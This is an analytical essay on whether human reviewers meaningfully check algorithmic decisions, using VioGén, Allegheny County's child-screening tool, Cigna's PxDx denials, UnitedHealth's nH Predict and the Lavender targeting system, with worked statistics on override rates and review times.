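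Eticas, a non-profit that audits algorithms, argues in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that the decision is being left to an algorithm, because protection depends on the score and officers keep the score in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas had offered the Spanish ministry a free confidential audit, which did not go ahead, so it examined the system from outside with a women's foundation. Its conclusion would follow if officers had kept scores they had reason to doubt. But they may have kept many because they agreed with them, particularly since the software calculated the scores from answers they had just entered.

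VioGén's ratings missed many women in danger. According to Spain's interior ministry, about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk reported further harm. At least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after an assessment. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 of these killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

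These figures are good evidence against treating a low rating as a sign of safety, but weaker evidence that officers followed the software when they had reason not to. If most women receive low ratings, many of the killings will fall in that group even when the software ranks risk fairly well. High ratings also bring protection, which may prevent the violence they predict. To find out whether officers ignored evidence, an investigator would have to read the 55 files and look for warnings that the officer knew about when accepting the rating.

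An officer who raises a rating also commits his force to more work, while accepting it creates no extra work that day. If a woman is later attacked, he can say that he followed the official assessment. Both are reasons to leave a low rating alone, although nobody has shown how much they influence Spanish police.

In January 2025, Spain's government announced a major overhaul of VioGén after questions about its effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The 95 per cent figure predates the overhaul, so it does not describe how police use the new version.

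### What an override rate can prove

Suppose a system handles *N* cases and gets *E* of them wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the errors and wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct outputs. The number of overrides is

*cE* + *f*(*N* − *E*).

The override rate alone is not enough to calculate *c*, which is what most people want to know about the reviewer. The table shows two offices that each handle 1,000 cases, one with a poor tool and an inattentive reviewer, and the other with a good tool and a careful reviewer.

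| | Poor tool, inattentive reviewer | Good tool, careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 50 | 5 |
| Share of errors the reviewer corrects | 10% | 80% |
| Errors corrected | 5 | 4 |
| Share of correct outputs wrongly changed | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 0.95 | 1.99 |
| Total overrides | 5.95 | 5.99 |
| Errors left standing | 45 | 1 |

Both offices have an override rate of about 0.6 per cent, the same as reported for Poland. Yet the first office leaves about 46 people with a wrong result, compared with about three in the second, counting both uncorrected errors and correct outputs that officials wrongly changed.

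An auditor who checked only the overrides would prefer the inattentive reviewer in the first office, because 84 per cent of the overrides there are correct, compared with 67 per cent in the second office. The careful reviewer in the second office has fewer real errors to find, so her occasional mistakes make up a larger share of her overrides.

The auditor should look at the cases nobody changed. In a random sample of 200 approvals, she could expect to find about nine errors in the first office and probably none in the second. She would need people to judge those cases without seeing the system's output, or they might accept the same mistakes.

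An override rate is more informative when the system's error rate has been estimated, because reviewers cannot correct more errors than the number of changes they make. Polish clerks changed six in every thousand profiles. If the tool put even one person in 20 in the wrong profile, or 50 in every thousand, clerks missed at least 44 of those 50 errors, or 88 per cent. By the same reasoning, if more than 5 per cent of VioGén's assessments were wrong, police must have accepted some of the errors. The Polish tool sorted every unemployed person in the country using a fixed list of answers, so it probably misclassified more than six in a thousand. The override rate is therefore good reason to suspect, though not proof, that clerks left errors in place.

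A high override rate does not prove good judgment either, since a reviewer who changed every third result at random would also have one. To show that people are exercising judgment, a researcher has to find that they change wrong outputs more often than correct ones. That normally requires planting errors, which would be hard to justify when the decision concerns a child who may be in danger, but in Allegheny County a software fault introduced errors.

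### How Allegheny County screens reports about children

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires an investigation of certain allegations, including serious abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate the rest, which are mostly allegations of neglect.

In August 2016 the county gave these staff the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The first version used two statistical models. One estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Each model produced a score from 1 to 20 based on county records such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of public services. Staff saw only the family's highest score across all its children and both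 models.

A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" flag, but staff could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes when caseworkers used the tool. A caseworker took the call, searched the family's records, assessed the danger and recommended what to do before she ran the tool, so she had already formed a view when she saw the score. She then passed the report and the score to a supervisor, who made the final decision.

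### What workers did when the scores were wrong

From August 2016 until December 2017, the tool miscalculated some scores, mainly because database queries wrongly returned zero. Suppose a mother had four earlier reports against her, but the query found none. The tool might then display a 12 instead of an 18. The caseworker could still see all four reports in the county's records.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced. The data covered 11,802 referrals, the county's term for reports about a family. The researchers left out cases where staff had no choice, and most of the remaining scores were right or nearly right.

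Workers paid attention to the tool. The overall share of referrals they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, but among families whose correct score would have triggered the flag, the share investigated rose from 58 per cent before the tool to 71 per cent afterwards.

Workers nevertheless overrode wrong scores more often than scores in general. They chose not to investigate 43 per cent of the referrals given a mandatory flag by mistake, compared with 34 per cent of all referrals given one. If they had always followed the screen, or overridden it at random, they would have treated true and false flags alike.

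Staff did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. They were about as likely to investigate families who should have had a mandatory flag whatever the displayed score, even when the foster-care score shown was more than 12 points too low.

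The results of the investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigated families with displayed scores in the same range, the county later provided services to more than half of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, but to only 15 per cent of the others. Investigators do not see the score, so they were not repeating it, but the family history that had alarmed the caseworker could also have influenced them.

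De-Arteaga and colleagues count a score as wrong if it differs from what the model should have calculated, but a correctly calculated score can still misstate a family's risk. Workers responded much less clearly to overestimates than to underestimates, except at the top of the scale, and more than half of the falsely flagged referrals still led to an investigation. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations, but others may have put families through an intrusive visit because of a database error.

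Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) returned to the question in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* with a more robust statistical method. They found a slight tendency towards automation bias where a supervisor had to approve a decision not to investigate. But overall, workers overrode the tool in most cases where it was wrong, and they avoided missing children whose risk it had underestimated. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from trained staff deciding real cases without knowing that anyone would later test them.

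The fault lasted about 17 months, even though caseworkers made good decisions in individual cases. A caseworker who corrects one score has no reason to suspect that the same error affects hundreds of others. To find such a fault, someone has to collect the cases where caseworkers disagreed with the score and look for a pattern.

### Whether overrides reduced racial disparity

Black families in Allegheny County are more likely than white families to face an investigation. Cheng and colleagues asked whether workers widened or narrowed this gap when they departed from the tool. They compared workers' actual decisions with a rule based on the score alone, under which every family scoring 15 or more would be investigated.

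The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and supplied a better dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reported the new results within days. The table gives the percentage of Black and white children in the families investigated, and the gap in percentage points.

| | Original data: Black / white | Gap | Corrected data: Black / white | Gap |
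|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5 / 41.2 | 11.3 | 50.5 / 42.7 | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0 / 51.0 | 20.0 | 67.9 / 50.0 | 17.9 |
| Workers using the tool | 61.8 / 52.8 | 9.0 | 50.2 / 43.1 | 7.1 |

In both datasets, workers using the tool produced less than half the gap that the tool would have produced alone. Before the correction, the tool had seemed 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers. In the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better.

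Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021. Many thought the tool gave families too high a score if they had used a lot of public services, since the county has no records of therapy that families pay for privately. The tool gave the maximum score, 20, to a report about a family with a long history of using public mental-health services. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing. Another caseworker thought the score was too low for a mother allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, and planned to override a recommendation not to investigate.

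These accounts make it plausible that workers narrowed the gap by using what they knew about each family. But the smaller gap does not prove this, because random overrides would have had a similar effect. If workers had reversed a random quarter of the tool's decisions in the original data, they would have investigated 60.5 per cent of Black children (three-quarters of the 71 per cent the tool selected and a quarter of the 29 per cent it did not) and 50.5 per cent of white children. The gap would have fallen from 20 points to 10. The study of the miscalculated scores is stronger evidence of judgment, because it shows that workers overrode the tool more often when it was wrong.

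The newest study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), is more favourable to the tool. It covers almost 80,000 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before staff had the tool, they were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced this gap by an estimated 3.3 points. Racial gaps also varied less from one caseworker to another afterwards.

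Most of the improvement came from families with the highest scores, whom staff had to investigate unless a supervisor approved an exception. In that group the gap fell by 6 points, or 65 per cent. Making overrides harder seems to have limited unjustified differences in how staff treated similar families, which complicates the case for human discretion. However, Fogliato and colleagues found some automation bias under the same rule.

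Rittenhouse and colleagues call Cheng's comparison "purely theoretical", because the county never intended the tool to work without people. That criticism is fair if the question is whether the county should have introduced the tool, but the comparison is still relevant to what might happen if staff stopped exercising judgment or a county under financial pressure removed them. Two of the three researchers on the 2026 study helped build the tool and still work with the county, which they disclose. Fogliato and colleagues had earlier found no significant effect on disparities, using data from a shorter period.

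The effect may also depend on the place. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection outside Allegheny County, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced unwarranted racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. In Allegheny County, the clearest improvement was among high-risk children.

### Why Allegheny's workers may have resisted wrong scores

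No experiment has compared the three systems, and their override rates measure different things. Allegheny's figure of 34 per cent covers only flagged referrals. Cheng and colleagues report a lower rate, 21 per cent of flagged children, but they used the dataset that the county later told them not to use. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that the county investigates as many families as its resources allow, so some overrides may reflect a shortage of investigators rather than disagreement with the score. Some differences in design probably still affect how often officials overrule the scores.

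| | Poland | Spain | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis of the score | Details about the person and set answers from an interview | Answers that a police officer enters | County records about the family |
| What the official knows beyond it | Whatever did not fit the set answers | Evidence and impressions that the questions do not cover | The caller's allegation and the full records |
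| Reported overrides | About 0.6% of profiles | About 5% of ratings | 34% of mandatory flags |

The most important difference is probably how much information officials had beyond what the software used. In Poland and Spain, the software largely processed what the official had just typed in, so the official had few independent grounds for doubting the result. The Allegheny tool worked from historical records, and caseworkers said it did not take proper account of the new allegation. One said it would ignore even a report that a father had killed the mother in front of the children. Staff therefore expected to know important things that the score left out, and they could check the records directly when the tool misread them.

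Like the Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit applications, Allegheny's workers received no explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but that workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

**Time** is harder to assess. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that workers had enough time to inspect the records. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that one reason for introducing the tool was that it uses information staff may not have time to review in detail. Both can be true if workers had time to look up the facts that seemed important but not to study hundreds of data items for every family. Comparing busy and quiet shifts during the 17 months of wrong scores could show whether workers caught fewer errors when they had more calls.

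**Supervision** made some overrides harder, because a decision not to investigate a flagged family needed a supervisor's approval and a written reason. But it also meant at least two people considered each report. Caseworkers and supervisors sat close together, overheard each other's calls and asked for advice when unsure. A caseworker who doubted a score could test her reasons on a colleague before writing them down, and she did not have to take sole responsibility for a decision that might turn out badly.

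Experience may have mattered as much as any of these. The workers in the 2020 study had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a family's records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The county's data identify each screener, so researchers could compare long-serving staff with people who joined while the fault was still producing wrong scores. If the newcomers caught fewer errors, the county would need to train new staff to judge cases without the score before letting them use it.

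## Approvals given in seconds: American insurance claims and bombing targets in Gaza

The time people spend on each case can sometimes show whether they are exercising judgment when an override rate alone cannot. In 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, reportedly signed denials in about a second each, too quickly to have read the patients' files. Israeli intelligence officers have said that in the first weeks of the Gaza war they approved people as bombing targets in about 20 seconds each.

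Rules required human judgment in both cases. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and the law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The evidence is stronger for Cigna because it includes the company's own records. The account from Gaza comes from anonymous officers, and the Israeli military disputes it.

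### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In late 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test because of persistent bone pain. It confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. The insurer Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill and sent him a letter saying that the test was not medically necessary. The medical director who signed the letter, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

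ProPublica published these details in 2023 after an investigation with The Capitol Forum, based on internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff. The process is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", and it worked as follows:

1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the illnesses for which it would accept each one.
2. Software compared the diagnosis on a patient's claim with the procedure.
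3. If the two did not match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director.
4. The medical director signed a batch of denials electronically without opening the patients' files.

One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team behind PxDx, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. His account is especially credible because he was defending the system. He considered it a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and said that reviewing each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle".

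### What an average of 1.2 seconds can prove

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna would have needed about 76 doctors doing nothing else for eight hours every weekday in January and February 2022, or 328 hours each.

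A few reviews may have been careful even if most were hasty, but the average time limits how many. If the average is *m* seconds, the share of cases that received at least *t* seconds cannot exceed *m*/*t*. With an average of 1.2 seconds, at most 1 per cent of the claims can have received two minutes or more, and reaching 1 per cent would require the doctors to have spent no time on the rest.

The number of denials supports the same conclusion, however Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had spent every working hour on PxDx, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Two of her colleagues handled more than 80,000 and 63,000, so three people signed most of the denials.

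If a review is too short for anyone to read the file, the reviewer cannot have exercised judgment about the patient. A longer review doesn't show that the reviewer did, because they may have spent the time on something else. Short reviews also don't prove that the denials were wrong, since the list might have been right about most of them. But the doctors contributed nothing that could have changed the result, which makes this the clearest example of rubber-stamping among the cases so far.

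### Why the savings depended on not reading the file

Under Cigna's ordinary procedure, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars. The tests on the PxDx list also typically cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay for them without review.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Staff estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review had cost even $200, reviewing all of those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the saving. Cigna added the test, although it acknowledged in its presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience".

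Requiring a doctor to decide each refusal normally costs the insurer money, so it has a reason to refuse only claims large enough to be worth disputing. PxDx kept the doctor's signature but removed almost all of that expense, so the company could profitably refuse small claims in large numbers.

Appeals could have made wrong denials costly for Cigna again, but in one document the company estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a denial. Even if every appeal had succeeded, Cigna would have kept the savings from the other 95 per cent of its denials.

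Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, much like the spreadsheet that ranked Robodebt's compliance officers. ProPublica does not report that anyone lost pay or a promotion for clearing too few. The incentive condition is therefore well supported for the company but less so for individual doctors. Workload also matters, but it was part of the design, since managers who expected doctors to read the files would not have given one doctor 60,000 in a month.

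### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, which the system approves automatically when the diagnosis code is correct. It also pointed out that reviews happen after treatment, so a denial does not stop anyone from receiving care. When asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, the company said this description was incorrect but declined to explain how.

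The point about timing is fair, though the patient may still have to pay a bill he did not expect. There is also a reasonable case for letting software compare codes. The public programmes Medicare and Medicaid automatically refuse to pay claims with the wrong codes, and a doctor would add little to that check. But they do not use automatic checks to reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna told van Terheyden that his test was medically unnecessary, a judgement that depended on his symptoms. The former doctors said that the claims routed for denial lacked basic facts such as the patient's race and gender.

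A longer review might not have helped him. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor considered the case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Nobody outside the company knows how many PxDx denials would be upheld in a proper review. ProPublica later reported on a congressional letter to Cigna, which cited an overturn rate of about 80 per cent for denials of prior authorization, where the insurer decides before treatment. The letter suggested that the rate for PxDx denials might be similar, but only "if these figures are at all illustrative".

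### The lawsuit against Cigna

Cigna members in California sued in July 2023, alleging that the company had promised a medical director's decision but used an algorithm, PxDx, instead. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that three of the six named plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had not had their claims reviewed through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and had sent none to these three, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary.

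Drozd let the other three continue with their claim that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the terms of their plans. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the system. According to Courthouse News, Drozd replied that this would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this contradicted the plan's plain language. At that stage he had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way.

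In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. It denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", and it denied the paragraph alleging an average of 1.2 seconds without offering another figure. A *Minute Order* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask to represent other members, and Cigna until 23 December to oppose that request. The court has not yet decided whether the denials were lawful.

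### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Many accounts combine the Cigna case with a lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, whose software does something different.

| | Cigna's PxDx | UnitedHealth's nH Predict |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Compares a diagnosis with a procedure | Predicts, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility |
| When the insurer uses it | After treatment | During the patient's stay |
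| Figure most often quoted | 1.2 seconds per denial | 90 per cent of appealed denials reversed |
| Where the figure comes from | Internal company documents | The plaintiffs' allegations |

The patients in the UnitedHealth case had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Suppose one of them, an 84-year-old woman, breaks her hip and goes from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, and nH Predict estimates that she will need 17 days there.

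UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the next steps at its subsidiary naviHealth. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to plan the patient's return home and to help set the date for reviewing whether she still needs the facility. At the review, the coordinator can extend her stay but cannot end her coverage. If the coordinator cannot tell whether further care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors examines her records and decides. UnitedHealth says these doctors do not rely on nH Predict when they deny coverage.

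If that is accurate, the patient receives an individual medical decision, unlike a Cigna member whose claim went through PxDx. The prediction could still influence the outcome before a doctor sees the file, because it affects when somebody asks whether the stay should end, and the doctor decides only the cases that a coordinator refers.

The plaintiffs allege that managers turned the prediction into a target. The medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that the company wanted staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. For a 17-day stay, 1 per cent is about four hours, so the target makes more sense as an average across many patients. A coordinator could then give one patient an extra week only if others left early. The plaintiffs also say the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. Coordinators could not deny coverage themselves, but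 they could respond to this pressure by sending a doubtful case to a doctor instead of approving another week.

If the allegations are true, this would be a strong form of the incentive condition. In March 2026 the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents that could help test them. The documents go back to November 2017 and concern the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and of medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care.

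Her *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using its subsidiary naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. Because UnitedHealth introduced both at the same time, the increase could have come from the new managers, their targets, the software's predictions or some combination.

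UnitedHealth has agreed to give the plaintiffs data on how many notices it issued telling patients that their Medicare coverage was ending. An expert could calculate the most time doctors could have spent on each case from the numbers of denials and doctors on duty, as one can for Cigna from the scorecards. A maximum of a few seconds per denial would contradict the company's account, though a longer one would not prove that the doctors used the time well.

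### What a 90 per cent reversal rate leaves out

The plaintiffs allege that patients who appeal against UnitedHealth's denials win about 90 per cent of the time. This figure covers only the few patients who appealed and does not directly measure the accuracy of nH Predict's predictions, though some accounts report it as the tool's error rate.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, ten patients appeal and nine of them win. Those nine denials were presumably wrong, and the one that survived was presumably right. Nobody has checked the other 990. If all of them were right, the insurer wrongly denied 0.9 per cent of the patients. If all of them were wrong, it wrongly denied 99.9 per cent. More generally, if a share *a* of patients appeal and a share *r* of those appeals succeed, the share of wrong denials lies somewhere between

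*ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*).

The range is narrow only when most people appeal. As in the Australian aged care reviews, people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, although someone recovering from a stroke may be too ill to appeal even if her case is strong. Some appeals may also succeed because of medical records that the first reviewer never received.

If the 90 per cent figure is right, it still gave the company good reason to have independent doctors check a sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

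### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrode them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that accompanies a contract. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims.

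UnitedHealth then tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. Elkins refused. In March 2026 she ordered the company to produce documents on how the tool works, what the company expected to gain from it and whether the tool's developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, along with records about nH Predict from the company's internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's source code, data or rules, so the plaintiffs may learn how managers wanted staff to use a prediction without being able to check how the software produced it.

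*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients and set a trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. Some of those dates may move, because on 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer, extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose a new timetable. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists another scheduling order on 18 September. By mid-October 2026 the court had not decided whether nH Predict took the place of doctors.

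Both lawsuits show how hard it is for a patient to prove which process produced a denial. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that insurers sometimes deny that an algorithm handled a plaintiff's claim, and that proving otherwise can be difficult. The insurer holds the records of what its doctors opened and for how long.

### What officers in Gaza said they checked

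On 3 April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation of an AI system of that name. *‘Lavender’* reported that the Israeli military had used the system to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets, so the following description of their work rests on anonymous testimony.

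In the first weeks of the war, the officers said, the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 people. Commanders gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists, and officers did not have to find out why the system had chosen someone or examine the intelligence behind the choice. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

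The officers checked that each target was a man because the armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check cannot detect a man whom the system has wrongly marked. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. If officers remove all 20 women, 80 of the remaining 980 targets are wrong, and the error rate has fallen from 10 per cent to about 8.2 per cent.

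They reportedly knew the system made mistakes. Abraham's sources put its error rate at about 10 per cent, based on a check of several hundred randomly chosen targets about two weeks into the war. Commanders then allowed officers to use the lists without further checks on each person. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 were errors, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of deaths.

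The 10 per cent figure may also be too low for some periods. According to the officers, the army accepted people with lower scores as targets when it ran short. A system usually makes more mistakes when its users lower the threshold, so a sample taken at one threshold is weak evidence of the error rate at a lower one.

### Whether the officers lacked time

The officers' own description suggests that something other than overwork explains the 20-second approvals. The source who mentioned 20 seconds told Abraham that he handled dozens of targets a day. If he handled 50, the approvals took him about 17 minutes a day. In a ten-hour shift devoted to the task, he could have given each target 12 minutes. At that rate, 25 officers could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about a month.

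He may have had many other duties, so this does not rule out the workload condition. But commanders who wanted longer reviews could probably have found enough staff to do them. The officers' account supports the other two conditions more strongly.

One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that the army constantly pressed them for more targets. Before the war, in a 2021 book written under a pseudonym, the commander of an elite Israeli intelligence unit described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, according to Abraham's article as quoted by Progressive Hub. A commander who sees approval as a bottleneck has a reason to shorten it. Cigna had a similar pressure for volume, although the consequences of an error are very different.

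Deference also played a part. B. said that officers at first checked the machine's output for errors, then came to rely on it and checked only the target's sex. They could have grown careless after a run of apparently good results. They could also have been deferring to their commanders, who had accepted the system's overall accuracy and told officers they could use its lists. An officer who doubted one name would have been questioning the commanders' decision as well as the machine's output.

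The sample check was a human judgment about the list as a whole, much as Cigna's list of approved tests was a judgment about patients in general. The check might have justified using Lavender to decide whom analysts should investigate, but an officer could not use it to determine whether a particular man was among the 10 per cent wrongly identified.

Besides the 20-second approval, officers had to consider how many civilians the bomb might kill, an assessment that Abraham's sources describe as very permissive in the early weeks. According to The Conversation, Abraham also reported on a system called Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to his family. A mistaken approval could therefore endanger everyone in the house.

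### The military's denial and the later reporting

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's summary (2024), the military's position is that the computer-generated data is only advisory and people make the key decisions.

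Part of this dispute is about what counts as selecting a target. If an officer has to approve every name, the military can say that people select the targets, even when the officer checks only one fact. Its rules may also have required an independent examination that officers skipped in practice. But the officers told Abraham that commanders had removed the need for a thorough check. The military's account contradicts this, and a general description of its procedures is not enough to establish which side is right.

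The officers' testimony deserves considerable weight because several people with direct experience described the same practice, and some of what they said reflects badly on them. It is still weaker than the evidence about Cigna, because the spreadsheets cover hundreds of thousands of denials, while the 20-second figure comes from one officer's recollection of his own work. Since that figure is not an average, the calculation used for PxDx cannot show how many targets received a longer review.

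Much of the coverage that followed repeats the same six accounts. According to Fortune (2024), +972 had shared them with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report is not independent confirmation. In December 2024 the New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order at the start of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. This supports what Abraham's sources said about permissive rules on civilian deaths, but it does not show how long officers spent checking a name. The military has not published any approval logs, which would settle much of the argument if they recorded when officers opened each file, what they looked at and how many names they rejected.

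### Whether a brief approval counts as human control

In early 2026 the American AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fell out over how the military could use Anthropic's models. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons, by which it meant weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement.

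The procedure that Abraham's sources described would probably not count as fully autonomous under that definition, because an officer approved each target. The department's policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves open how much an officer must know before approving a strike. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would therefore allow 20-second approvals unless it also specified what evidence the officer must examine.

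## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a system's errors

The evidence from Cigna and Gaza concerns how long people spent on each approval and cannot show what they would have done with more time. Experiments can address such questions because the researcher knows which outputs are wrong and can change one condition at a time.

An experiment also needs a comparison group to separate automation bias from errors that reviewers would make on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice and then made a diagnosis, with an AI system's help in some cases and without it in others. The researchers chose difficult cases, which can mislead both doctors and software. Suppose the system suggests a wrong diagnosis, and 50 of 100 doctors who see the suggestion make that diagnosis. If 40 of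 100 doctors who never see it make the same mistake, the suggestion accounts for only about ten of the 50 errors.

### Civil servants and police officers

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

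In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, following advice more readily when it fits one's stereotypes. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, shortly before the experiment, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

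These results are good evidence that people don't trust machines more than human experts. They are weaker evidence that officials would catch a machine's errors, because someone who follows any confident adviser would treat the algorithm and the expert alike and still approve a wrong output. The teachers were also fictional, so nobody bore the consequences of a bad decision.

*‘Just like I thought’* found that Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. This is encouraging if an officer's intuition is sound, since he will resist bad recommendations. But he will also resist good recommendations that contradict his prejudices, so a fair system cannot be relied on to correct an unfair officer.

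### Hiring and lending with fair and unfair advice

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The researchers programmed one version of the system to be fair, while the other discriminated.

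Participants followed advice from the discriminatory version as often as advice from the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair version showed less gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions.

A reviewer who sees one case at a time may have little chance of noticing that a system is biased against a group. Suppose a bank's software rejects 30 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men with the same finances. A loan officer who opens one rejected woman's file sees a borderline application that could plausibly have been refused. Somebody would have to compare many files to see the bias, so giving the officer more time for each one might not help.

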